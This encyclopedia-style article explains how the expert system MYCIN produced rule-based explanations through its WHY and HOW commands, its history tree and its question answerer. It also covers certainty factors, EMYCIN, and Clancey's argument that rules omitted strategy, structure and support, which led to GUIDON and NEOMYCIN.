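# Rule-based explanations in AI and Tim Miller's critique of them

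## Expert systems and the demand for explanations

A rule-based explanation accounts for a program's conclusion by showing the rules the program applied to reach it. The first programs to produce such explanations were expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s. They gave advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge taken from human experts, usually as if-then rules. Explainable AI (XAI) is the present-day research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people, and it extends the same task to other kinds of program. In 2017, the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that XAI relied too much on researchers' intuitions about what a good explanation is.

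The best-known expert system is MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student at Stanford University, developed it from 1972 with computer scientists and specialists in infectious disease. A physician typed answers to its questions, and MYCIN printed the names of the likely bacteria and a recommended antibiotic with its dose. Hospitals never put it into routine use, but developers in many other fields copied its design. Bruce Buchanan and Shortliffe collected the project's papers in a book in 1984. Its opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, defines an expert system as an AI program that solves complex problems at the level of an expert, that people can understand, and that accepts new knowledge easily. A program that diagnosed every patient correctly but that no physician could understand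 would not meet this definition.

### Rules, facts and an interpreter

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues divide a rule-based system into production rules, a database and a rule interpreter.

A production rule is an if-then statement that lets the program draw a conclusion when its conditions hold. For example, under MYCIN's RULE009, if the organism is gram-negative (a result of the gram stain, a laboratory dye test that sorts bacteria into two large groups) and is a coccus (round in shape), there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*. MYCIN had about 200 such rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

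The data base holds general facts, such as which sites in the body are normally sterile, and facts about the current patient. The patient facts accumulate during the consultation as the physician answers questions and the rules yield conclusions. The rule interpreter is a procedure that contains no medical knowledge. It selects the next rule to try, checks the rule's conditions against the data base and records the result.

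This separation made explanations easy to produce. Each rule was executable code in the programming language LISP, but its fixed pattern also let the program inspect it as text and translate it into English. The physician therefore saw a translation of the code that had just run, and nobody had to write a separate commentary that might stop matching the code. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, adds that each rule was meant to be a self-contained chunk of medical knowledge, which made it a convenient unit for explanation. But he calls displaying the current rule "a first approximation" to saying why the program has asked a question.

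### Backward chaining

An interpreter can run rules in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts with the known facts and draws whatever conclusions follow. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, in which the interpreter starts with a goal, finds the rules that could settle it, and treats their conditions as new subgoals. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe describes how an entire consultation grew out of the attempt to apply one rule. The rule's first condition is that the patient has an organism requiring therapy, so the interpreter had to determine whether any organism was causing significant disease and identify it.

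Suppose the program is trying to identify an organism grown from a patient's blood. A laboratory may already have reported the identity, so the program asks the physician first. The physician does not know. The interpreter then fetches a stored list of every rule whose conclusion concerns identity, and comes to RULE009. The first condition is about the gram stain. If the data base has no value for it, finding the stain becomes a subgoal, and because this is also laboratory data, the program asks the physician, who answers that the stain is negative. The second condition is about the organism's shape. The program asks again, and the physician answers "coccus". Both conditions hold, so the interpreter records *Neisseria* as a candidate with a strength of .8. It then tries the other rules on the list, because .8 is not conclusive and other evidence may support a different identity.

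If the physician had answered "rod", the interpreter would have dropped RULE009. If the database had already contained "rod" when the rule came up, a preview step would have discarded the rule before the interpreter asked the physician about the stain.

A backward-chaining system asks about a gram stain because it needs the answer to apply a rule and needs the rule to pursue a goal, though the question can look arbitrary to the person answering it. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands let the physician inspect these links between questions, rules and goals. Van Melle reports that medical experts new to the system often struggled with backward chaining, but soon learned to organize their knowledge to suit it.

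### Certainty factors

The .8 in RULE009 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 that MYCIN uses to represent how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. A value of 1 means the conclusion is definitely true, -1 means it is definitely false, and 0 means either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against it balances. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the developers recalled that they needed something like this because their medical collaborators kept using phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to". *The Certainty Factor Model*, a later review, calls the scheme the standard way of managing uncertainty in rule-based systems.

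Facts as well as rules have certainty factors. A physician who was unsure of an answer could add a whole number from -10 to 10, which the program divided by ten. Shortliffe says one reason for using whole numbers was to discourage comparisons with probability. The interpreter calculates the strength of a conclusion by multiplying the certainty of the weakest condition by the rule's own factor. If the physician is certain of the gram stain but enters "coccus" with a 5, the weakest condition has a certainty of 0.5, and RULE009 supports *Neisseria* with 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

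A second rule may support the same conclusion. Two positive factors *a* and *b* combine as

*a* + *b*(1 - *a*).

If the first rule contributes 0.4 and the second contributes 0.5, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 - 0.4) = 0.7. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.6 below certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order of the rules doesn't change the total. The formula doesn't account for overlap between pieces of evidence, and totals rise quickly, with five rules of 0.4 each reaching 0.92.

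The meaning of the numbers is less clear than the method for combining them. A few came from published statistics on disease. According to the developers, most combined the likelihood of a conclusion with how serious it would be to miss it. For example, *Pseudomonas* is an aggressive bacterium that resists most common antibiotics, so the rules gave it extra weight in burn patients to make sure that the treatment took account of it. A factor of 0.2 might mean that the evidence raises the probability by 20 per cent, or that the person who wrote the rule was only 20 per cent sure of any connection. A physician who sees the number on the screen cannot tell which. MYCIN also translated the factors into words ("strongly suggestive" from 0.8 upwards, "weakly suggestive" below 0.4), which are ambiguous in the same way.

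Some of the arithmetic was also outside the rules. The interpreter treated most conditions as unmet if their certainty was 0.2 or lower, a cut-off the developers had added to avoid pointless questions. Until about 1977, this could produce odd results when evidence conflicted. Eight or nine favourable rules could raise a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, just below the cut-off. The developers later changed the formula for conflicting evidence, and the same case came out at 0.99. Someone who had read all of those rules in English would still not have known why the hypothesis disappeared, because the reason was in the interpreter.

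In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later described the limitations of the certainty factor model and recommended belief networks, a similar representation firmly grounded in probability theory. These limitations seem to have had little effect on MYCIN's performance. Its developers found that changing the certainty factors hardly affected how well it performed, which suggests that most of the program's competence came from the content of its rules.

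### Why physicians and builders wanted explanations

In 1973 Gorry published an essay reviewing work at M.I.T. on computer advice about kidney disease, which the Stanford group came to regard as a landmark. The M.I.T. program used decision analysis, a mathematical method for choosing among actions under uncertainty. It made good decisions, but Gorry was dissatisfied with it. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN group's account of how it came to study explanation, quotes his demand that a program be able to "explain the reasons for its actions" in terms that the physician can understand. He wanted the program to identify the facts it used and the steps of its deduction, so that an expert could correct them, and to let the user find out easily what it knows about a given subject.

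Gorry wanted explanations for the experts who would use and improve the program directly. The Stanford group extended his demand to every physician who might ask MYCIN for advice, based on what it called intuition. Almost ten years later, the group surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The survey showed what physicians wanted, but not what effect explanations would have on them.

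Looking back in 1984, the group gave five overlapping purposes for explanation: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion.

Explanations were meant to help people understand both the contents of the knowledge base and the line of reasoning in a particular case. Builders need this understanding to maintain the system, and users need it to use the system well. Debugging was the earliest motive in practice. Shortliffe first had MYCIN display its current rule, in raw LISP, so that he could find his own errors. The group saw only later that an English version might help a physician. Explanations were also meant to educate, because users who learn something from a program are likely to return to it.

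The group saw explanations as a way to win acceptance from the potential users and managers who decide whether to adopt a system. It argued that they will be more likely to trust the system on new cases if they follow its reasoning on several test cases and find it reasonable. Explanations also serve to persuade physicians that a particular recommendation is sound. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice, so they must understand why the advice is appropriate, and sometimes they need to be convinced that it is.

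These purposes can conflict, though the group treated them as needing much the same information about the program's workings. Someone looking for an error needs to see exactly what ran, including the parts that look foolish, but an account that leaves those parts out might be more persuasive.

### Faithfulness, insight and trust

Because the purposes differ, an explanation can succeed by one measure and fail by another, and it helps to keep three measures apart.

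Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the program did to produce its output. Scott and colleagues point out that a rule-based system need not imitate human reasoning, so a display of RULE009 can be faithful to MYCIN even if no microbiologist has ever thought that way. An explanation can also be accurate but incomplete, as with the hypothesis that was dropped at 0.199.

Insight is what the explainee (the person who receives the explanation) understands from it. One test is whether they can now do something new, such as predict the program's answer in a similar case or recognize a case that its rules do not cover. A medical student who reads RULE009 learns that a round, gram-negative organism points to *Neisseria*, but not why. A good lecture on bacteria would explain why, but it would not be a faithful explanation of MYCIN's output, because nothing in the lecture helped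 produce that output.

Trust is the explainee's willingness to rely on the system. An explanation may raise trust by giving real grounds for confidence or merely by looking thorough, so trust alone is a poor measure of an explanation. A more useful measure is warranted trust, which is reliance that matches how reliable the system actually is. A physician who follows MYCIN when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong has warranted trust, while one who always follows it trusts it more but is worse off. To tell these physicians apart, an experimenter has to count how often people accept good advice separately from how often they accept bad advice.

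Rule displays could plausibly lead to warranted trust, because they let physicians check the grounds for a conclusion. Suppose a laboratory technician misreads a slide, and the physician enters "coccus" for an organism that is really a rod. MYCIN's conclusion will be wrong, but the display lists the organism's round shape as one of the grounds, so a physician who looks at the slide again can catch the mistake. An error in the rule itself is harder to catch, because the display gives no reason for believing the rule. The physician must already know enough about bacteria to doubt it.

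The group's argument about acceptance is weaker here than it may appear. Managers and physicians would probably be more willing to rely on the program if its behaviour seemed reasonable on several test cases. Whether they would be right to do so depends on how closely later patients resemble the test cases, and on whether people can recognize bad reasoning when the program presents it in confident English.

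Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes MYCIN's explanations as "entirely in terms of its rules and goals." Those rules did drive the program's conclusions, and few later AI systems have been able to show their actual grounds so directly. But Gorry had asked for reasons in the physician's terms, and a rule is a reason in the program's terms, even when translated into English.

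## How MYCIN explained itself by showing its rules

MYCIN's explanation facility grew out of RULE, a debugging command Shortliffe used to display the program's current rule. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the group then wrote a translator that let RULE print a readable if-then statement instead of LISP. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, this was the only explanation the program could give.

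A physician who typed RULE when the program asked about an organism's shape would have learned that RULE009 needed the answer, but not why the program was trying RULE009 or where it had got the gram stain. Over the next two years Randall Davis, a new member of the project, filled both gaps as part of TEIRESIAS, the program he wrote for his doctoral thesis. He renamed the command WHY and made it repeatable, so that each further WHY led one step closer to the program's overall goal. A second command, HOW, traced the reasoning back towards the evidence. Carli Scott, who was finishing a master's degree, and Clancey extended a separate component that answered typed questions. The explanation facility reached its final form by late 1976, and Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) described it for other researchers in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*.

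### A replay of the program's steps

*Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, describes the design's assumption that a replay of what a program did can explain its behavior, provided the replay has the right level of detail. If a chess program justified a move by reporting that it had picked the best one, that would be too little detail to show how it chose. A list of every transfer between the machine's registers would be too much detail for anyone to follow the chess. For MYCIN, Davis took the use of one rule as the smallest step worth reporting. He changed the interpreter to record every attempt to apply a rule, and he organized the record by the program's goals.

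A replay suited MYCIN because medical experts had supplied its rules in their own vocabulary, and because people are used to reasoning from if-then statements. It would suit other programs less well. In the chapter's example, a replay of the arithmetic behind a complex electrical network would teach hardly any physics, since the viewer would have to work out what each number meant. Even for MYCIN, according to the chapter, the group had not tried to prove formally that the steps were intuitive enough to explain anything.

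The designers ranked accuracy first, then comprehensibility, then speed and ease of use. According to the chapter, they were tempted to hide the less impressive parts of MYCIN's behaviour but didn't, because a tidied account would have been useless for finding errors. As a result, a physician who asked for an explanation early in a consultation could uncover operations that made sense only to a programmer. The first eight or nine questions looked like all the others, but the program generated them while it was starting up, partly by non-standard means.

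### Translating and searching the rules

In LISP, the first condition of RULE009 is `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`. SAME tests whether an attribute has a given value, CNTXT stands for whichever object the program is considering, GRAM is the gram stain, and GRAMNEG is the value "negative". SAME has a sentence template with blanks, and each of the other terms has a phrase that fits into a blank. Filling the blanks gives "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". Scott and colleagues count 60 basic elements of this kind, and every rule combines a few of them. An expert could therefore add a rule made only of existing elements without writing any explanatory text.

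Each function also has a description of its arguments and their order. CONCLUDE, the function that records a result, takes the object, the attribute, the value, the certainty of the conditions and the rule's own certainty factor, in that order. The program uses these descriptions to search its rules as well as print them. To find every rule that could identify an organism as *Neisseria*, it takes the stored list of rules that conclude something about identity and keeps those with NEISSERIA as the third argument. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, observe that one part of the system is then reading code that another part executes. The interpreter's preview step also uses these descriptions.

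### The history tree and the specialists

Davis's record takes the form of a history tree. Each node stands for a goal and lists what the interpreter did about it: the question it put to the physician, the rules it tried, and whether each rule succeeded or which condition made it fail. When a rule's condition sent the interpreter after a further fact, that fact became a new goal underneath. Scott and colleagues print part of the tree for a patient with an unknown organism, which the program calls ORGANISM-1:

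- **Goal: identity of ORGANISM-1.** Question 7 to the physician. RULE009 failed, RULE003 succeeded, and there were other rules.
  - **Goal: gram stain of ORGANISM-1.** Question 11 to the physician. No rules.
  - **Goal: category of ORGANISM-1.** RULE037 succeeded, and there were other rules.
    - **Goal: whether the patient acquired ORGANISM-1 in hospital.** Question 15 to the physician. No rules.

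(The published tree has RULE009 failing on its first condition, the gram stain. But the dialogue from the same consultation gives the organism as a gram-negative rod, so it was presumably the second condition, on shape, that failed.)

The interpreter, which had no templates, was harder to explain than the rules. The developers wrote procedures called specialists, each for answering one type of question, and built their own knowledge of the interpreter into them rather than trying to have the explanation program read the interpreter's code. The specialist that looked for rules about *Neisseria*, for instance, relied on a programmer's knowledge that the interpreter kept a list of rules for each attribute.

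Some parts of an explanation are therefore more reliable than others. The text of a rule comes from the code that ran, but the account of why the interpreter tried that rule comes from the history tree and the programmers' understanding of the interpreter. If someone changed the interpreter without revising the specialists, that account could be wrong.

### WHY and HOW in a consultation

Scott and colleagues show a physician using four commands in the consultation about ORGANISM-1. After fourteen questions, the database lists the organism as a gram-negative rod that is facultative, meaning it can grow with or without oxygen. Question 15 is whether the patient's illness is a hospital-acquired infection.

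When the physician types WHY, the program first prints its interpretation of the question, which is why it is important to determine whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. It then gives the next goal up, determining the organism's category, and the rule that connects the two, RULE037. It prints the conditions that already hold (the stain, the shape and the oxygen requirement) separately from the one still open, that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital. If the open condition also holds, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria. The program prints RULE037's second conclusion, weak evidence (.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, last because it doesn't concern the current goal.

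The physician types WHY again, this time to ask why the category matters. MYCIN uses the category in RULE003 to determine the organism's identity. One condition of this rule already holds, because the blood culture came from a sterile source. The other is that the organism and at least one member of its category "agree with respect to the following properties: air conformation". If they do, there is strong evidence (.9) that each matching member is the organism's identity. "Air conformation" seems to mean the organism's oxygen requirement. The English translation follows the code closely, but it isn't how a physician would explain the rule to a colleague.

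The physician now asks about evidence instead of goals. The program has numbered every line of its answers, and line 1.3 of the first answer was the finding that the organism is facultative. In response to HOW 1.3, the program cites RULE027, which gave evidence of .8 that the organism is facultative and .2 that it is anaerobic, meaning it grows only without oxygen. When the physician enters HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, the program answers "You said so" and refers to question 11.

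The reply to HOW 1.3 shows that the certainty of the oxygen requirement was only .8. The reply to the first WHY might have suggested otherwise, because it listed the requirement as already established, next to the gram stain, without giving its certainty. The .8 in RULE037's conclusion is the rule's own factor, not a measure of certainty about this patient. The interpreter multiplies it by the certainty of the weakest condition, so RULE037 can contribute at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the case for Enterobacteriaceae. The display reproduces the rule accurately, but a physician who took .8 as the strength of the conclusion would overestimate it.

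WHY moves up the history tree from a goal to the rule and the higher goal that required it, and HOW moves down from a fact to the rules or the answer that supplied it. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN book, illustrates the upward movement with an example in which one rule leads from A to B, another leads from B to C, and the program asks for A in order to determine C. The first WHY displays the rule from A to B, and the second displays the rule from B to C. The chapter says a simple history of rules is enough for reasonable explanations because the program always works towards an explicit goal, which gives each rule a purpose, though it also calls the result "a minimal explanation system".

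The physician can also ask HOW about a goal the program hasn't finished. In an example from *Explanation*, the program asks whether a culture contained a significant number of organisms. The physician asks WHY three times, which leads first to whether the organism is causing significant disease, then to where in the body the infection is, and finally to which organisms the treatment should cover. Asked HOW about this last goal, the program replies that RULE162 has already added *Bacteroides* to the list, that it is using RULE095, and that it has yet to try RULE115. The physician can then inspect any of these lines of reasoning, including the one the program hasn't started.

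### Answering typed questions

WHY and HOW apply to the question on the screen. For all other questions, MYCIN had a general question answerer, which accepted English during or after the consultation. Shortliffe wrote the first version. He had taken a course in computational linguistics and realized he could not solve language understanding in one part of a dissertation. Kenneth Colby, whose program PARRY imitated a paranoid patient in conversation, persuaded him to search for keywords instead and take advantage of the limited vocabulary of infectious disease.

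Scott and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "When do you decide that an organism is a contaminant?" The program first looks up each word in a dictionary of about 1,400 words and replaces it with a standard synonym, so that "decide" becomes "conclude". It then compares the sentence with about 50 patterns. The words "when do you conclude" match a pattern for requests to see rules, and the rest of the sentence specifies what those rules must conclude. Next, the program scores the attributes that the remaining words could refer to and keeps the most likely one, which is whether the organism is a contaminant. Finally, it finds ten rules that reach conclusions about this attribute and lets the physician choose which to read. Under one of them, RULE006, there is strong evidence (.8) of contamination if the culture came from a sterile source and the organism is definitely one of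 three listed types.

MYCIN needed only to look in a table to answer questions about general medical facts, such as the usual dose of streptomycin or the organisms likely to be found in the throat. It could also describe patterns across rules. A physician who asked how it recognized *Pseudomonas* learned that the relevant rules mostly use the site of the culture, the gram stain and the organism's shape, and that the stain and shape tend to occur together. Davis had written code that produced these summaries from the rules.

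The developers expected most questions to be about the patient at hand. The program could answer five types:

| What the physician wants to know | Example | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The value of an attribute | To what class does ORGANISM-1 belong? | The recorded conclusions |
| How the program got that value | How do you know that CULTURE-1 was from a sterile source? | The rules that concluded it, or the physician's own answer |
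| How it used a fact | How did you use the aerobicity of ORGANISM-1? | The rules that used the fact, and those that failed |
| Why it did not look for a fact | Why didn't you need to know whether ORGANISM-1 is a contaminant? | The rules that would have needed the fact, and why none of them did |
| What a rule contributed | What did RULE295 tell you about ORGANISM-1? | The rule's conclusions, or the reason it failed or never ran |

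Some answers are much fuller than anything WHY could produce. When a physician asks how the program concluded that ORGANISM-1 is *E. coli*, it lists three rules with the running total of certainty after each (.47, .55 and .74), and adds that the physician had already suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of .3. The answer about aerobicity, the organism's oxygen requirement, lists three rules that used the fact, five that failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but failed for some other reason.

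The answerer could also explain what the interpreter had done. When asked why it hadn't used RULE112, the program replied that the rule would have led to circular reasoning, and offered to display the circle. To identify the organism, it had tried a rule about earlier organisms that might be the same, which led to a rule about oxygen requirements, and then to one about the organism's category. RULE112 could have determined the category, but only if the organism's identity had already been established.

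The interpreter kept no history of rules it never tried, so to answer a negative question, such as why the program ruled out streptococcus, the specialist had to search the rule set for them. If a question rested on a mistake, the program answered a corrected version. For example, a physician who asked why it hadn't concluded that the organism was *E. coli*, when it had, was told how it reached that conclusion. But the program had no general ability to reason about its answers. To find out whether two organisms had the same identity, the physician had to ask about each one and compare the replies.

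### What the design guarantees and where it stops

A rule trace explains a question or conclusion by showing the rules and goals the program used to reach it. MYCIN's traces are faithful in a strong sense because they come from the record of the computation. MYCIN cannot cite a plausible rule that played no part in the case, and it replies "You said so" only when the physician did.

The guarantee covers only what the record contains, and the smallest thing recorded was the use of a rule. *Explanation* acknowledges one consequence, which is that a physician could read every condition in a rule and have no clue that their order mattered. The people who wrote the rules sometimes ordered the conditions so that the interpreter would pursue certain attributes first, and nothing in the system marked these rules. Parts of the program were also not written as rules. The procedure for choosing drugs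 was written directly in LISP, and Clancey worked on moving it into rules so that the explanation routines could reach it. Some of the calculations for adjusting doses were too mathematical for rules, so the group adapted that code separately to provide explanations.

MYCIN was also limited in how it could interpret questions. WHY always meant "which goal and rule require this answer?" A physician who typed it at question 15 might instead have wanted to know why infections acquired in hospital tend to involve different bacteria, or whether the answer could still change the treatment. RULE037 leaves out the medical justification that the first question asks for. The program printed its interpretation before answering, so the physician could notice a misunderstanding but could not select another meaning. In a seminar in 1979 and 1980, the group examined MYCIN's inadequate answers and found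 simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what patient information was available, and what the user and the program had already discussed.

The answers also came in small pieces, usually one rule at a time, and the physician had to put the argument together. In an example from Scott and colleagues, a physician asks whether the program looked for a blood count. It did not, because the only rule that needed the count was about contamination, which the program never had reason to consider. The physician asks why not, gets a list of six rules that includes the one about the blood count, picks another, and reads that it failed because of a condition about a particular *Corynebacterium*. A further question confirms that the program did not suspect this organism. The physician needs three typed questions and two requests for details to reach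 one reason, and four of the six rules remain unexamined.

The question answerer also did not use earlier exchanges. Each question had to be complete on its own, so the physician had to type "ORGANISM-1" every time, even after five questions about the same organism. The WHY and HOW commands used a little context, since a second WHY continued from the first and HOW could refer to a numbered line. But the program did not track what the physician already understood, so a student and a specialist who typed the same command got the same answer.

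### EMYCIN and the commercial shells

Very little of MYCIN's explanation facility depended on medicine. When the group removed the medical knowledge to make EMYCIN, a general tool for building expert systems, it kept the facility almost unchanged. A developer who wrote rules for a new field and supplied English phrases for its attributes could also use WHY and HOW. The group used EMYCIN to build several systems in medicine and engineering, including PUFF, which interpreted tests of lung function, and SACON, which advised engineers on structural analysis. By 1982, others had reproduced the two commands in the programming language Prolog.

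Tong reports in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* that almost all commercial expert system shells (ready-made tools like EMYCIN) used this type of explanation. They could explain why the system was asking a question, how it had reached a conclusion, and what the current rule or variable was. But most shells explained the rules themselves with text that a person had written in advance and attached to each rule, instead of translating the rule's code.

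Tong's own system, JEMAH, which translated English into Malay, combined both approaches. It recorded each grammar rule it applied, so it could list the steps by which the English verb "activate" had become "menggerakkan". It also printed a description beside each rule's name, such as "constructs an infinitive clause". These descriptions came from a separate file, so if someone changed a rule without updating the file, the explanation would name the right rule but misdescribe what it did.

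Textbooks took up the design too. *Knowledge Representation Issues*, a chapter of an AI textbook, teaches "how" as a way of moving down a proof tree and "why" as a way of moving up it, and illustrates both with a program that reasons about electrical wiring. The user asks whether a light is lit, the program asks about the position of a switch, and the user types "why" five times. The first four answers each give a rule one level further up. By the fifth, no rules are left, and the program replies, "Because that is what you asked me!"

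## The reasons and strategy that the rules left out

Soon after William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, he came across a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight years old. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew every word of the rule but not why it was correct. He wrote an essay about it that April, and wondered whether a program that didn't understand the rule either could really be reasoning.

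The puzzle became a practical problem when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. MYCIN's rules came from experts, and its designers had meant its explanations to educate, so a tutoring program could presumably use both. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reports surprise at how little the explanation facility could do for a student. A physician who consults MYCIN has to judge one recommendation, but a student has to learn to handle the next patient without the program. GUIDON could show a student any rule but couldn't explain why it was true or why MYCIN asked its questions in a particular order. Davis, who wrote the WHY and HOW commands, had pointed out in 1976 that MYCIN lacked both kinds of knowledge.

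### Why a rule is true

Tetracycline builds up in growing bones, a process called chelation, and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. The rule includes neither fact, and MYCIN could give correct advice without them. The steps between the child's age and the ban are the same in every case, so there was no benefit in working through them each time. Physicians skip such steps too. When Clancey asked them to justify rules they followed, they often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reciting steps they normally went through.

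RULE543, the steroids rule, has a similar gap. *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) prints the rule with four conditions: the infection is meningitis, the program has only circumstantial evidence about its cause, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four hold, there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (.1).

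In one consultation, the program asks whether a patient called J. Smith is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician types WHY three times and gets RULE343, RULE395 and RULE543 in turn. Under RULE343, a patient who isn't a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. Under RULE395, a patient who isn't immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. The physician then answers "no" to the original question, and the program concludes, without asking about corticosteroids, that J. Smith has received none.

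All three displays are accurate, but none shows that steroids weaken the immune response and leave the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body. RULE395 relies on this fact to infer that the cause is absent when the effect is absent. A student who doesn't already know the medicine can't tell why the three rules belong together.

Some rules need much less explanation. MYCIN classified an unknown organism as *Bacteroides* by its identifying properties, and it inferred from common knowledge that a male patient isn't pregnant. Other rules followed from definitions. For example, a drug that the gut absorbs poorly doesn't count as adequately administered if the patient swallowed it. Clancey thinks it is enough in these cases to say what kind of rule it is. Rules that rest on a causal process are harder to explain, because the process can be described at any level of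 detail. He sets out one chain for the tetracycline rule:

tetracycline in a child → chelation in growing bones → discoloured teeth → undesirable change to the body → don't give the drug.

Every arrow could be expanded, and expanding the first soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. But most people stop asking when they reach the black teeth, because they already know why those are undesirable. Clancey concludes that an explanation satisfies listeners when it connects with something they already understand. The right amount of detail therefore depends on the listener. Wallis and Shortliffe explored this problem in a prototype.

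The familiar idea is often more general than the rule. Under another MYCIN rule, a white blood cell count below 2.5 suggests *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* or *Klebsiella*. Clancey explains this rule by first moving to broader concepts. A low count is leukopenia (a shortage of white cells), a form of immunosuppression, which makes the patient a compromised host. He then moves to narrower ones. Compromised hosts are prone to infection by organisms already in the body, including gram-negative rods such as the three bacteria in the rule. MYCIN couldn't have produced this explanation because it had no attribute for leukopenia and its knowledge base didn't include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

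Clancey's group tried the idea in a small program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection: an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to *Diplococcus*, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and makes the patient a compromised host. This is far more informative than the rule, but the reader still has to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

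Clancey argues against rewriting the rules themselves in terms of the disease process, because a program can't directly confirm many of the steps in that process. Physicians often use the diagnosis to work out how an organism got into the body, rather than the other way round. They turn to causal reasoning when a finding is unusual, or to check a diagnosis they have already reached. So the knowledge that best explains a rule may be a poor basis for conducting a consultation, and a program that has to do both needs to store some of its knowledge twice.

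### Why this question comes first

RULE535, the alcoholism rule, begins with the same three conditions as RULE543: meningitis, only circumstantial evidence, and a bacterial cause. It then requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The interpreter investigates the conditions in order. Meningitis comes before bacterial cause so that the program establishes the broad diagnosis before narrowing it. Age comes before alcoholism so that the program doesn't ask whether a small child is an alcoholic. The screen shows all five conditions in the same way, although only the last is evidence about which bacterium is responsible.

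The order of the conditions was deliberate, but Clancey calls the order of the rules "completely arbitrary". To find out what kind of meningitis a patient had, the interpreter tried every rule with a conclusion about the kind of meningitis in numerical order, which was the order in which the developers had entered them. The program therefore considered alcoholism (RULE535) before steroids (RULE543).

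In one consultation, MYCIN asked in turn about surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, inflammation of the epiglottis, ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. The interpreter was working through its list of rules, and often one question came before another only because somebody had typed in its rule first. A student could therefore look for a line of thought that wasn't there. The order also caused a problem when GUIDON interpreted a student's own questions, because a student with good reasons for a different order would seem to be departing from the model.

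MYCIN did follow a sensible plan at a higher level. Clancey traced the order in which the interpreter settled its main goals and found that it worked from the general to the specific. It first established that there was an infection, then what kind, then which cultures were contaminated and which showed significant growth, and then the identity of the organism. After that, it determined whether any meningitis was bacterial and which further bacteria the treatment should cover. This plan would have been worth teaching, but Clancey had to reconstruct it by diagramming how the rules called one another.

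### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey names three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules left implicit or omitted. Strategy is the plan a problem-solver uses to order its goals and hypotheses. Structure consists of the classifications that connect the plan to a particular field, such as common and unusual causes of a disease. Support is the knowledge that justifies a rule.

The strategy behind RULE543 is to look for factors that would widen the range of possible diagnoses. The structure places steroid use among the factors that make a patient a compromised host, and gram-negative rods among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. The support is the effect of steroids on the immune response. Structure is the least obvious of the three, but the strategy depends on it, because a program can't follow the instruction "consider unusual causes" unless its knowledge base marks certain causes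 as unusual.

### NEOMYCIN's general meta-rules

Davis had already given MYCIN a way to control the order of its rules through meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. Under Meta-Rule 002, if the infection is a pelvic abscess, there is suggestive evidence (.4) that the program should try rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning gram-positive rods. The underlying principle is to consider common causes first, since Enterobacteriaceae cause more pelvic infections than gram-positive rods do. But the meta-rule gives only the order that follows from this principle for one disease. Other diseases would need their own meta-rules, and a student could read all of them without finding the principle.

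Clancey and Letsinger therefore rebuilt the knowledge base as a new program, NEOMYCIN, in which general meta-rules refer to the medicine only through labels and variables. One is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them". Suppose the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis. The program looks up the label "unusual causes" for that disease, finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*, and adds them to its list of hypotheses. While pursuing gram-negative rods, it finds that leukopenia is relevant, but first asks whether the patient is a compromised host. Physicians also tend to ask the broader question first, and NEOMYCIN has an explicit meta-rule for this habit.

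*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes how the program turned this plan into explanations. NEOMYCIN had 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 meta-rules for carrying them out. None of the tasks or meta-rules mentioned medicine. The premise of each meta-rule checked the medical knowledge or the history of the consultation for something with a certain property, such as a recent finding with an obvious follow-up question. Its action then asked a question, applied a medical rule or started another task. Every time a task started, the program recorded what the task was about and which meta-rule had called it.

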